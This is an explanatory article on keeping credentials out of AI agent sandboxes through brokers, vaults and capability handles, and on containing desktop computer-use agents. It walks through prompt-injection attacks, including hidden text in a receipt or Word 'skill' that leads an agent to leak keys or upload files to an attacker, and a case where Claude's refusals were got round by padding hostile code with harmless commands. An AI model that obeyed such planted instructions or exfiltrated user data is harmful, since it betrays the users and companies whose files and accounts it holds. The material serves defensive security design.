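Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a credential broker for Docker Sandboxes, which run agents in isolated environments on a developer's computer. As of late 2026, the broker is a proxy, a program that receives the sandbox's network requests and passes them on. The real key is in the computer's keychain, and the sandbox contains only a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed". When the sandbox sends a request to a service listed in its configuration, the proxy fetches the key and writes it into the request's authorization header, a labelled line separate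 from the request's main content (the body).

The proxy adds keys only to encrypted (HTTPS) requests. If a request to a permitted host is unencrypted, the proxy forwards it without the key, because anyone on the network path could read a key sent that way.

The user can limit a key to one sandbox and make it available only during installation. The proxy then stops adding the key before the agent launches. Since the real key never entered the sandbox, the setup script can't leave a copy behind. However, if another credential for use during the session covers the same host, the proxy keeps adding credentials there.

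The keys still need protection on the user's computer. On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker saves them in a file, and any program that can open the file can read them. Docker can also run a command on the user's computer to fetch a key when the proxy needs it. Docker tells users to keep any scripts these commands run out of folders that the sandbox can write to. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could edit a script, and Docker would run the edited version outside the sandbox.

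### One claim, step by step

Suppose the expenses agent runs in a Docker sandbox and needs to file a $42 taxi claim. The company has registered the finance key as a custom secret, a feature that Docker still labels experimental. The request would travel as follows:

1. The agent's script reads the environment variable FINANCE_KEY, which contains a random placeholder. It prepares the claim and puts the placeholder in the authorization header.
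2. The script tries to open an encrypted connection to the finance service. The connection reaches the broker, which checks the destination against the sandbox's network rules and refuses any host they don't allow.
3. Encryption would normally hide the header from every program between the script and the finance service, so the broker answers in the service's place. It presents a certificate, a signed statement of a server's identity, with the finance service's name on it. The broker's own certificate authority has signed this certificate, and the script accepts it because the sandbox's list of trusted authorities includes that one. The broker can now decrypt the request.
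4. The broker checks that the company registered the secret for this host and this header. It fetches the real key and puts it in place of the placeholder.
5. The broker opens a second encrypted connection, this time to the real finance service, checks the service's certificate and forwards the request.
6. The finance service accepts the key, records the claim and replies with a claim number.
7. The broker searches the reply for the key, masks any copy it recognises and sends the reply back to the script. The script prints the claim number, and the harness adds it to the model's context.

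| Party | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Model | The variable's name, the claim, whatever the script prints, and possibly the placeholder |
| Code in the sandbox | The placeholder, the claim and the reply |
| Session log | Whatever the harness records, which may include the placeholder |
| Broker | The placeholder, the real key, the claim and the reply, all unencrypted |
| Computers between the broker and the service | Encrypted data, its destination and its size |
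| Finance service | The real key and the claim |

If the finance service rejects the claim and the script logs the whole request for debugging, the log now contains a placeholder instead of the key. But the broker handles every key and claim unencrypted, so an attacker who took it over would gain far more than one who took over the sandbox.

### Vaults and tool proxies

A hosted agent can't use a keychain on a user's laptop, so the provider stores the credentials. In Claude Managed Agents, a vault holds one end user's credentials, and the customer attaches it when starting a session. The original design kept credentials in the same container as the code that Claude wrote. Anthropic says an attacker who obtained these credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions. Giving each token fewer permissions would have helped, but Anthropic didn't want to rely on a guess about what an increasingly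 capable model can't do with a limited token.

The service now separates the two. For tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, the model outputs only a tool's name and arguments. A proxy receives the call with a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault, calls the tool server and returns the result. Neither the harness nor the sandbox ever receives the credential. If the finance service offered a "file claim" tool, the expenses agent wouldn't even need a placeholder.

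Command-line programs send their own requests, so they can't use this proxy. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a second kind of credential for these programs. This credential works much like Docker's placeholders. OpenAI offers similar vaults in its Agents API. The table compares the three placeholder systems as of late 2026.

| | Docker's custom secrets | Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI Agents API |
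|---|---|---|---|
| Where the proxy inserts the key | Headers | Headers, body or both | Headers |
| Which hosts can receive it | A list, with wildcards allowed | A list, or any host | A list of exact names |
| Does the proxy mask keys in replies? | Yes, in part | No | Not documented |

OpenAI's service uses two lists of hosts. One controls where the sandbox can connect, and the other controls where the proxy may send the key. If the finance service were only on the first list, the agent could reach it, but the request would arrive with the placeholder instead of the key, and the service would reject it.

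The two hosted services also differ in how quickly a customer can replace a credential. Anthropic checks the vault again during a session, so a replacement takes effect without a restart. An existing OpenAI sandbox keeps the old credential, so the customer has to start a new session to use the replacement. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault doesn't revoke it at the service that issued it or stop a running session, so a company that suspects a leak has to do both itself.

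OpenAI's placeholders work only in sandboxes that OpenAI hosts. Anthropic tells customers who host their own sandboxes to run their own proxy. Some hosting companies provide one. Vercel's firewall, for example, adds credentials at the network boundary, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (philschmid, July 2026) shows the same arrangement for agents on Google's Gemini API, with a dummy GitHub token in the sandbox.

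### Where Managed Agents keeps its repository token

A coding agent in Managed Agents can also send changes to a private GitHub repository, which requires a token. Anthropic's engineering post on Managed Agents says the service uses the token to copy the repository into the sandbox, then wires the token into the "local git remote". A remote is an address stored in the repository's settings file, which is in the sandbox, so any code there could read the token if the address contained it. The post says the agent never handles the token itself, but that doesn't rule out the agent's code being able to read it.

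In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, the blogger hi120ki takes the post to mean that the token is embedded in the remote, but concludes that code in the sandbox can't access any credentials. These statements can't both be true if the token is in the settings file as plain text.

*Managed Agents*, a reference file for developers that appears to come from Anthropic, says git requests pass through a proxy that adds the token after they leave the sandbox. A companion page says code in the container can't read the token. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* says customers can replace the token during a session, which is consistent with this design, but it doesn't say where the service keeps the token.

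The token is therefore most likely outside the sandbox, and the remote probably sends git's requests through the proxy. No published test confirms this. A customer could check by attaching a repository with a disposable token, then searching the sandbox's files and environment for the token.

### How a real key can get back into the sandbox

A placeholder is harmless by itself, but the broker replaces it with the real key in any request that satisfies the broker's rules. An attacker who controls the agent can look for one that also reveals the key.

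The first protection is the list of hosts that can receive the key. Managed Agents also lets a customer allow any host, but Anthropic strongly recommends listing specific ones. If both the key's settings and the sandbox's network rules allowed any host, malicious instructions in a receipt could get the expenses agent to send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real key.

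A permitted host can also reveal the key. By default, Managed Agents replaces placeholders in request bodies as well as headers. Suppose malicious instructions in a receipt lead the agent to write the placeholder in a claim's description. The proxy would replace it with the real key, and the finance service would save the key in the description. The agent could then open the claim and receive the key in the reply, because the proxy changes only outgoing requests. Limiting replacement to headers would prevent this particular attack.

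Some services repeat a request's headers in their error messages, so the key could come back even with that limit. Docker's proxy searches replies for each custom secret it has inserted, including versions in three common encodings. Docker says this can't guarantee secrecy, because a service could split the key across several fields, and the proxy doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSocket connections, which stay open for traffic in both directions.

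Many services also let a program exchange a long-lived secret for a temporary token. When code in the sandbox makes this exchange, the proxy inserts the secret, but the new token arrives in the sandbox, where any code can read it. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange elsewhere and store the resulting token in the vault. Docker's proxy keeps the real token outside the sandbox for sign-ins it manages, unless the configuration turns this off. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack channels, has a setting that administrators can use to block requests to several Google services that create new credentials.

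### Cases that fit badly

Replacing a placeholder works only if the program sends the secret itself. Amazon's cloud services instead expect a signature. In simplified form, the program computes

s = HMAC(k, r)

where k is the secret, r is the request and HMAC is a standard function that turns the two into a short code. The program sends s, and Amazon uses its own copy of the secret to check it. In a sandbox, the program would compute HMAC(p, r) from the placeholder p. The result is a wrong signature, and the request contains no placeholder for the broker to replace.

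A broker could support this only by computing the signature itself, with separate code for each signing method. OpenAI recommends keeping the key in the customer's own application and letting the agent call the operation as a tool. For SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, Docker keeps the private key outside the sandbox. Programs inside can request signatures but can't copy the key.

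Database connections often don't use HTTP, the protocol of web requests, so a web proxy can't find the password in them. 21st.dev, whose agent platform has a similar proxy, tells customers to use an ordinary environment variable for database drivers, which lets the agent read the password. A tool that runs the queries outside the sandbox would avoid this. Any credential that has to be in the sandbox can at least have limited access. For example, Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes giving the sandbox tokens that work only for the storage folders a customer attaches to the agent.

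Other programs reject the broker's certificate. Some use their own list of trusted authorities instead of the sandbox's, and others accept only one particular certificate for their service (certificate pinning). Both kinds would refuse the connection in step 3 of the taxi claim, before sending the placeholder. If the program uses its own list, the company can usually add the broker's authority. With a pinned certificate, the company may have to let the connection through without decrypting it, but then the broker can't insert the key. Turning off certificate checks would make the connection work, but the program would then accept any server's certificate, including an impostor's.

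Some programs check a key's format when they start and reject a placeholder that doesn't match. Docker lets the user choose a placeholder in the expected format.

### If traffic can go around the broker

Suppose the sandbox has a second route to the internet. If the expenses agent's script used that route to contact the finance service directly, the request would arrive with the placeholder instead of the real key and fail. The key would stay secret because it was never in the sandbox.

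The company would still lose control over where its data goes. A hijacked agent could send receipts to any server, along with any temporary tokens or passwords that had reached the sandbox. Anthropic avoids this in Claude Tag by making its proxy the only way out of the sandbox. If a request matches a credential rule, the proxy adds the credential and forwards the request. If the host is only on a general list of allowed hosts, the proxy forwards the request without a credential. It blocks all other requests.

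Some set-ups, such as the one in a tutorial from the software company ZenML, use a proxy setting in the sandbox's environment to send the agent's requests to the credential proxy. The agent's code can ignore or delete this setting, so the network itself has to block every other route. Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for that blocking when the customer hosts the sandbox.

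### Giving the agent an operation instead of a key

A basic broker checks a request's destination and then adds the key, but the agent still decides what the request contains. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, April 2026) describes a prototype broker that also limits what the agent can ask for.

The agent requests an operation. The broker checks the request against the company's policy, which may allow it, refuse it or require further approval. If the policy allows the operation, the agent receives a handle, which is a reference to that one permission. The expenses agent's handle might let it only submit new claims to the finance service, with fields for a date, an amount, a category and a receipt number.

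To file a claim, the agent sends the handle and the contents of the fields. It also sends a sequence number, a random value that it may use only once and the current time, so that an attacker can't record the message and send it again later. The broker checks that:

- the message comes from the session that received the handle
- the handle hasn't expired and nobody has revoked it
- the agent hasn't used up its allowed number of calls
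- the type of request, host and path match the permission
- the body isn't too large and has the permitted fields.

The broker then makes the request itself with the real key, removes any credentials from the reply and records the event in a log that reveals later tampering. With this handle, a hijacked agent couldn't use the finance key to change an employee's bank details. It could still file a false claim, since a made-up amount has the same format as a real one.

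The two designs don't always differ this much. Claude Tag's proxy, for example, can limit a credential to one part of a service or to read-only requests.

CapSeal also handles SSH differently than Docker does. Jin and colleagues argue that an agent that can request signatures still has powerful access that is hard to limit. CapSeal's broker therefore runs the remote command itself, after checking it against an approved pattern and confirming the remote computer's identity. Existing programs that expect to request signatures would need changes.

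### What the tests show

Jin and colleagues used fixed prompts and scripted runs to compare their own prototype with two set-ups that gave the agent direct access to the secret. The prompts included harmless tasks, attempts to make the agent reveal a secret, and attempts to use the secret for an unauthorised host, path or command.

| Outcome | Both direct-access set-ups | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| API key leaked | 100% | 0% |
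| SSH credential leaked | 0% | 0% |
| API or SSH credential used without authorisation | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless requests completed | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows that CapSeal kept the API key hidden. The unauthorised-use tests don't show any benefit, because those attempts failed even when the agent had the key. This is a serious gap because CapSeal's main advantage over a simpler broker is that it limits what the agent can do with a hidden key. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0–3.7% for unauthorised use, which implies about 100 trials per result. But repeating a fixed prompt 100 times provides little evidence about how CapSeal would perform against an attacker who tries different ones.

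In tests on local servers, CapSeal added little delay. It raised the median time for a web request from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds and for an SSH command from 7.470 to 7.678 milliseconds. Each median comes from 500 measured trials. A user wouldn't notice the difference over the internet, where a request often takes tens of milliseconds.

Jin and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't control the computer running the broker, and they didn't test SSH on real remote hosts. They treated misleading tool descriptions as a separate experiment and gave no attack results for it.

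Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, tested the company's own product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. The vault adds a key to requests for one configured service. They ran two experiments from inside Corvic's sandbox, one with a GitHub credential and one with a credential for FRED, an economic data service. All 16 security checks gave the results they had written down in advance.

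The GitHub request succeeded although the code had supplied no credential, which showed that the vault was adding one. The researchers found no credentials in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 common file locations. They also sent requests to three public services that repeat whatever they receive, and none received a key. OpenAI's API, an unrelated service, reported that the request had no credentials. Two internal addresses where cloud machines can often obtain credentials didn't respond.

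The FRED request failed because the vault's configuration put the key in a header, while FRED takes it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues report this failure separately from the 16 security checks because the vault didn't expose the key. Moving a key into a vault can still break a working connection if the vault is misconfigured.

Sixteen hand-picked checks of two credentials can't estimate how often the vault would fail. The researchers searched for known key formats, so they could have missed an unusual one. They also didn't run any prompt-injection attacks on an agent using the vault. Other attacks they didn't try include:

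- **Redirects:** a server tells the client to repeat its request at another address, and the vault might send the key there too.
- **DNS rebinding:** an attacker changes which computer a host name leads to after the vault has approved the name.
- **Token capture:** an attacker intercepts the new token when the vault renews an expired one.
- **A compromised service:** the permitted service itself is hostile and could put the key it receives into a reply.

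## What harm is possible when the secret stays hidden?

A hijacked expenses agent can misuse the finance key without seeing it. It can write a false claim and send it to the finance service, and the broker will add the real key because the request is going to the right host. The main objection to hiding credentials is that it prevents an attacker from copying the key but not from using it through the agent.

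Kenney and colleagues accept that harm is still possible when their vault hides a key. They scored eight threats with and without the vault by multiplying two ratings, each from 1 to 5. With the vault, the score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because hiding a key with write access does not remove that access. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements.

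### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate access for them. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler (a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own folder, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

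The compiler had permissions from two sources, its own folder and the user, and couldn't specify which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, each of which identifies one resource and gives permission to use it. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics file and one supplied by the user for the debugging output. A user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no such capability to supply.

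The expenses system has two possible deputies, the broker and the agent. The broker holds the company's key and adds it to any request that fits its rules. The agent can send such requests, and it reads text from both the employee and strangers. If a receipt tricks the agent into filing a false claim, the broker receives a valid request from the right session and cannot detect that the receipt prompted it.

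Capabilities help an agent less than they would have helped the compiler. CapSeal's handles are close to Hardy's idea, but a hijacked agent can still use one to file a false claim. A programmer could make the compiler always use the user's capability for the user's output, but nobody can yet make a language model reliably separate the employee's request from the text of a stranger's receipt.

### How Claude Cowork sent files to an attacker's account

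Claude Cowork's virtual machine blocked most internet addresses but allowed api.anthropic.com, because the product needs Anthropic's API to work. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, a security company showed how an attacker could use that exception. The attack in PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* went as follows:

1. The user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential real-estate files.
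2. The user adds a Word document from the internet that looks like a skill. It contains hidden instructions in tiny white text on a white background, along with an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the files with the skill.
4. Claude follows the hidden instructions and runs a command that sends the largest available file to Anthropic's file-upload service, using the attacker's key.
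5. The network proxy checks the destination, finds it on the approved list and forwards the request.
6. Anthropic's service saves the file in the attacker's account, because the key belongs to that account. The attacker can then open it.

The user didn't have to approve any of these steps. The stolen file in the demonstration included financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration, and in a separate test it got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to upload customer records. These were researchers' demonstrations, and neither PromptArmor nor Anthropic describes any real victims.

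The attack didn't use any of the user's credentials. The attacker supplied the key and misused the agent's permission to read the folder and contact Anthropic. Keeping all the user's secrets outside the virtual machine therefore couldn't have prevented it.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same route in claude.ai on 25 October 2025. His account, *Claude Pirate* on Embrace The Red, describes how Claude copied the user's last conversation into a file and uploaded it, with a limit of 30 megabytes per upload. Claude often refused because the visible API key looked suspicious, until Rehberger surrounded the hostile code with harmless commands. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, but said five days later that this had been a mistake. Rehberger suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

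Anthropic later fixed Cowork in much this way. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and forwards only those with the machine's own session token, so it rejects a request with the attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from another address, since the agent could use them to reach a blocked site through an approved one.

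Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other API customers. The agent's code also runs there, so code that gained full control of the machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

### What approving a domain allows

Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants access to every function reachable through it. For the expenses agent, the finance service's domain might offer functions to:

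- file a claim
- download colleagues' past claims
- change the bank account for reimbursements
- invite an outside user
- create another API key
- send automatic reports to an outside address.

The agent needs only the first of these. The finance service may refuse some of the others if the company's key lacks permission, but that doesn't protect the company when the attacker supplies a key. The agent could attach the company's receipts to a claim in the attacker's account at the same finance service, and a rule that checks only the domain would allow it.

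The same problem affects domains that developers approve for downloading software. When Rehberger tested claude.ai, its default list included GitHub and the package registries npm and PyPI, all of which also accept uploads. Embrace The Red warns that other domains on the list might allow similar attacks.

A broker can apply narrower rules. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes a broker from the software company LangChain that can add a GitHub token only to requests for certain paths, such as those beginning with "/repos/". But GitHub uses the same path to read a repository and to delete it, so a safe rule also has to check the request's method, which specifies whether to read, change or delete something.

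Besides checks like CapSeal's on the host, path and format, Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the customer account, the amount of data and whether the user is entitled to make the request. Checking the customer account would have stopped the Cowork upload. Checking the amount of data might catch an agent that normally sends small receipts but then sends 30 megabytes. The company would have to write these rules for each service and update them when the service changes. Even then, a false $42 taxi claim could pass every check.

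### Credentials that appear during the task

An approved service may return the hidden key in a reply. It may also issue a new credential to the sandbox, which makes recovery harder. If a hijacked agent uses the hidden finance key to create a second key, the second may still work after the company revokes the original. The company would have to look for every credential the agent created during the session.

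Neither route appears to have been used in a well-documented real attack on a broker so far. The tests by Kenney and colleagues don't show how serious the risk is, because the services that repeat requests back never received a key to return. A direct test would need a service that repeats requests back and is approved to receive the key.

There are documented cases of agents using credentials they find. The coding agent in Dhuri's experiment did this, and the agent in the Cowork attack used the attacker's key from a document. A broker protects only the credentials registered with it, so the company also has to remove old keys from the agent's workspace. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, warns that agents may use orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any more, to gain wider access.

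A hijacked agent could also ask the user for a credential, such as a password, through elicitation, an MCP feature that lets an agent request more information during a task. NIST notes that MCP includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way, but a user may still type the password if the request looks routine.

### A leaked key and a hidden key

Suppose the expenses agent also uses the employee's mailbox. In one failure, the agent's key leaks, but it can only read mail and expires after ten minutes. In another, the key never leaks, but an attacker controls the agent, and the key can send and delete mail for a year.

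| | Leaked key | Hidden key |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Anyone with a copy, from any computer | The agent, through the broker |
| What can it do? | Read mail | Send and delete mail |
| How long does it work? | Ten minutes | A year |
| What could an attacker do? | Copy private messages | Send false invoices in the employee's name and delete the replies |
| Can the company stop it early? | Yes, by revoking the key, but ten minutes leaves little time to notice | Yes, by revoking the key or disconnecting the agent |
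| Could a person approve each action at the broker? | No, because the attacker can go around the broker | Yes |

The hidden key could easily cause more harm than the short-lived one, even though it was never exposed. But the short-lived key could still do damage. At ten messages a second, an attacker could use it to copy 6,000 messages before it expired, and one of them might contain a password-reset link that gives the attacker access to another account.

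Hiding a key doesn't reduce its scope, which is the set of operations it permits. Harm that nobody notices can continue until the key expires, but someone who spots it can revoke the key sooner. Requiring approval for each action can stop one bad email without ending the agent's access to the mailbox.

A short token lifetime may not limit the agent, because LangChain's broker can request a new token from the company's login service whenever it has none stored for that host. If each token lasts ten minutes, a stolen copy soon becomes useless, but a hijacked agent can keep working as long as the login service issues new ones. The company therefore also needs an end date for renewals. Revocation may also be delayed. If the broker stores a token at 11:55 for ten minutes and the company stops issuing tokens at noon, the agent may still have access until 12:05, unless the mail service rejects the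 token sooner.

Some protections against stolen tokens have the same limit. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the sender must prove that it holds a private key linked to the token. A thief with only the token can't use it. But if the broker holds both the token and the key, it will also supply the proof for a hijacked agent's requests. NIST (2026) has also finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

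NIST's August post points to Rich Authorization Requests as a way to limit the scope of an agent's access. This is an extension of OAuth, the common standard for giving programs limited access to an account without sharing its password. It lets a program request permission for a specific action instead of a broad category. For example, an agent might receive permission to email one receipt to the accounts department, but not to send mail in general.

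The broker or a person needs to see the whole request to approve a single action. LangChain's broker supplies only the destination's host and port when it asks the company's login service for a token, so the service can choose whose token to use but can't check the message. People tire of approving requests, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions such as emailing outsiders and deleting mail.

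### Should an agent act as the user?

If the expenses agent acts as the employee, the company doesn't need to create a second set of permissions, and the agent can't open records that the employee can't. Closing the employee's account when they leave may also end the agent's access. Kenney and colleagues report that the security non-profit OWASP recommends running tools with the user's permissions. They themselves prefer separate logins for each user over a shared administrator token.

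An agent with its own permissions can become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Suppose the company gives a shared expenses agent access to everyone's claims. An intern could ask it for the director's travel records, and the finance service would allow the request because the agent has permission, even though the intern doesn't.

An agent acting as an employee may inherit far more access than it needs. An agent meant only to file claims might also be able to approve budgets or read salary data because the employee can. If it files a false claim, the finance service will record the employee as the filer. NIST argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system operating them. The company can then suspend an agent without locking out the employee.

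Government cybersecurity agencies, including CISA in the US, also recommend treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow permissions, according to Enterprise Security Tech. Two industry coalitions told NIST that records should distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did, Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

Anthropic suggests that the answer may be a blend. One way to build this is to allow only actions in

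U ∩ A ∩ T

where U is the set of actions the user may take, A is the set the agent may take and T is the set the task needs. The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. If the employee can file claims and approve budgets, the agent can file claims and read everyone's records, and the task is to file claims, then the agent may only file claims. The intern couldn't use the agent to read the director's records, because the intern's own permissions don't include them. The finance service could record both identities. A false claim would still be possible, because filing claims is in all three sets.

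This blend seems better than either simple option when an agent works for one person who is present. It is harder to apply when an agent serves a department or runs on a schedule. For example, if the employee who set the schedule moves to another job, it is unclear whether the agent should lose access, keep that employee's old permissions or use someone else's.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the concept paper for NIST's project on agent identity, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set the least access an agent needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They also ask whether a user who is allowed to read several separate sources is also allowed to read what the agent produces by combining them.

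### What NIST and MCP have decided so far

The concept paper came out in February 2026 and drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST published ten principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Each agent should have a separate, accountable identity that the company can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are high. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for a record of its actions that the agent can't alter.

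To prevent confused-deputy attacks, NIST recommends combining delegation, minimal access, separate policies and access decisions that follow fixed rules. According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. The principles are therefore design goals, and NIST has not yet demonstrated a system that meets them.

In November 2026, the project page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, run by NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), offered a summary of the responses to the concept paper and was still inviting feedback on new material as it appears. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US federal agencies now have to use for AI. NIST plans to end the project with a practical guide that includes example systems.

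MCP's authorization rules use OAuth. As of June 2025, according to an essay from TinyFish, they included narrow permissions and tokens tied to a particular server. The agent's software names the tool server when it requests a token, and other servers should reject that token. A malicious tool server that received a token from the expenses agent couldn't use it at the finance service.

TinyFish points out that these rules adopt the core mechanisms of capabilities without mentioning the earlier research. They also have the same limit as capabilities when used with language models. If hostile text in a receipt causes the agent to send a false claim to the finance server, the claim will carry the right token, which doesn't show whether the request came from the employee or the receipt.

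## What changes when the agent controls a desktop?

The expenses agent finishes its work by typing the month's totals into an accounting program that has no API. When the agent files a claim online, a broker can check the request and add the key, but clicking a button in the accounting program gives the broker no request to check. The program is already open, runs outside the sandbox and has the employee's access.

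### The computer-use loop

Computer use means operating software through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and clipboard. It works in a loop:

1. The harness takes a screenshot. It may also read the accessibility tree, a list of the windows, buttons and text fields that programs provide for screen readers.
2. The harness adds the image or the list to the context and calls the model.
3. The model outputs an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type.
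4. The harness passes the action to the operating system, which delivers it to the program much as it would a person's click or keystroke.
5. The harness takes a new screenshot, and the model uses it to check the result and choose the next action.

Some agents divide the third step in two. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for copying live desktops, describes Agent S3, which first plans what to do and then works out where on the screen to do it.

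The model usually receives a smaller image than the one on the screen. As of October 2026, the command-line version of Claude Code shrinks a 16-inch MacBook Pro's screenshots from 3456×2234 pixels to about 1372×887, which leaves about 16% of the pixels, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. If the model chooses the point (400, 300) in the small image, the matching point on the full-size screen is about (1008, 756). Small text may become unreadable, and misreading a digit in an accounting program can lead to a wrong total.

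Anthropic calls computer use the broadest and slowest of Claude's tools. Claude therefore tries a dedicated connection to the service first, then a shell command or a browser tool, before resorting to computer use. This order also helps containment, because an agent using a "file claim" tool can fill in only a few fields, whereas an agent controlling the mouse can press any button in the program.

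### Why rules on files and commands don't cover a click

*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how users can limit the files and network connections available to the commands that Codex runs. Those limits don't apply to the accounting program, because the employee started it rather than Codex.

Suppose the company's rules prevent the agent's code from opening the payroll folder, changing files outside the receipts folder and contacting any server except the finance service. A hijacked agent with control of the desktop could get around all three rules:

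- **Reading:** The agent clicks File and Open in the accounting program and chooses the payroll file. The operating system checks whether the employee may open it, not whether the agent may. The next screenshot puts the salaries in the model's context.
- **Writing:** The agent opens the department's budget in a spreadsheet program, types over a figure and saves the file.
- **Sending:** The agent attaches the payroll file to an email and clicks Send. The mail program has its own internet connection, which the sandbox's egress rules don't cover.

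Each program becomes a confused deputy, and the operating system has no reason to object, because employees open files and send emails all day.

The harness also sends each screenshot to the model's provider, so data leaves the computer. OpenAI's *Computer Use* (May 2026 version) tells users to treat everything visible in the target app as material Codex may process. It also warns that changes Codex makes through a desktop app may not appear in its review pane until the app saves them to a file that the project tracks, so a developer who checks the agent's work only in that pane could miss a changed setting.

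### What desktop tasks need and what they get

Ambient authority is access a program has because of the account it runs under, whether or not the task needs it. On an office computer, this can include personal files, login cookies, API tokens and connections to the company's internal services.

In May 2026, Huang, Asch and colleagues compared this access with what desktop tasks use. They recorded the files and system calls used when Agent S3 and a person did the same tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for computer use. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program.

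| | Available on an unrestricted machine | Used in the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of system call | More than 400 | About a quarter |
| Files | More than 100,000 | Orders of magnitude fewer |

The file result is more useful for containment, because hiding the files that the task doesn't need would stop the agent from emailing an unrelated payroll file. Blocking the 300 or so system calls that the task doesn't need would make the operating system harder to attack, but it wouldn't prevent that email. The remaining quarter of the 400 calls is still about 100, and these almost certainly include the calls for reading files and using the network.

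Such a limit is harder to set than it appears from the figures, because a company has to choose the files before the agent starts, whereas the researchers counted them after the fact. The researchers also didn't measure access to signed-in accounts, which may be the most valuable access on an office desktop.

### Three places to run the agent

A company can reduce ambient authority by giving the agent a desktop with less on it. The table compares a separate machine, a separate session on the employee's computer and the employee's own desktop.

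| Placement | What it protects | What a hijacked agent can still reach | What the agent can't easily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine or cloud PC | The employee's files, windows and signed-in accounts | Files, accounts and network services that the company makes available there | The employee's open windows and unsaved work |
| Separate session with its own account | The employee's windows, clipboard and most private files | Shared folders and programs available to all users | The employee's open windows, and programs installed only for the employee |
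| The employee's own desktop | Only what the harness's rules withhold | Potentially anything the employee can use | Very little |

An attacker who controls an agent in a virtual machine would need to exploit another flaw, such as one in the virtualisation software, to reach the employee's computer. A separate session gives weaker protection because both accounts use the same operating system, but it uses less memory and is easier to set up alongside the employee's own work.

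Microsoft sells the first kind of placement as Windows 365 for Agents, which gives each agent a Windows PC in the cloud. The product exists largely because many programs have no API, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*. Microsoft's June 2026 post *Windows platform security for AI agents* says that if an attacker compromises the agent, the damage stays within a disposable cloud PC. This is true of files and settings on that PC, but if the accounting program there connects to the company's real accounts, a false total will end up in them.

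Huang, Asch and colleagues point out that the user has to move data and open work to a cloud desktop, while a second physical computer is expensive and lacks the user's current work. These drawbacks of separation are small for the expenses agent, which needs one program and a list of totals, but would be much larger for a designer who wants help with a half-finished drawing. The company should therefore put the expenses agent on a separate machine, with a login that can only enter totals in the accounting program.

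TClone is an attempt to avoid this choice. It copies the user's whole live desktop, including open programs and their memory, and lets the agent work in the copy. The user can then accept the result, merge part of it or discard it. Copying is fast because the original and the copy share memory until one of them changes it. TClone made copies up to 4.9 times faster than a standard virtual machine system and cut the time to complete whole tasks by a factor of up to 1.9. It is a research prototype that requires changes to the Linux kernel, so an office could not install it today.

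Neither discarding a copy nor rolling back memory can recall an email that the agent has already sent. The copy also starts with the user's cookies and credentials, so a hijacked agent can misuse them there unless TClone's security rules block it. If several copies run at once, each might send the same email or submit the same form. Huang, Asch and colleagues say such a system needs separate controls on actions with outside effects.

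### The separate workspace in Windows

Microsoft has been adding the second kind of placement to Windows in stages. *Experimental Agentic Features* (Microsoft, 2025) describes the first version, called agent workspace, as it stood in December 2025, when it was a preview for people who test early versions of Windows. Each agent had its own account and desktop, so it could work while the person used the computer. The feature was off by default, and an administrator who switched it on enabled it for every user of the computer.

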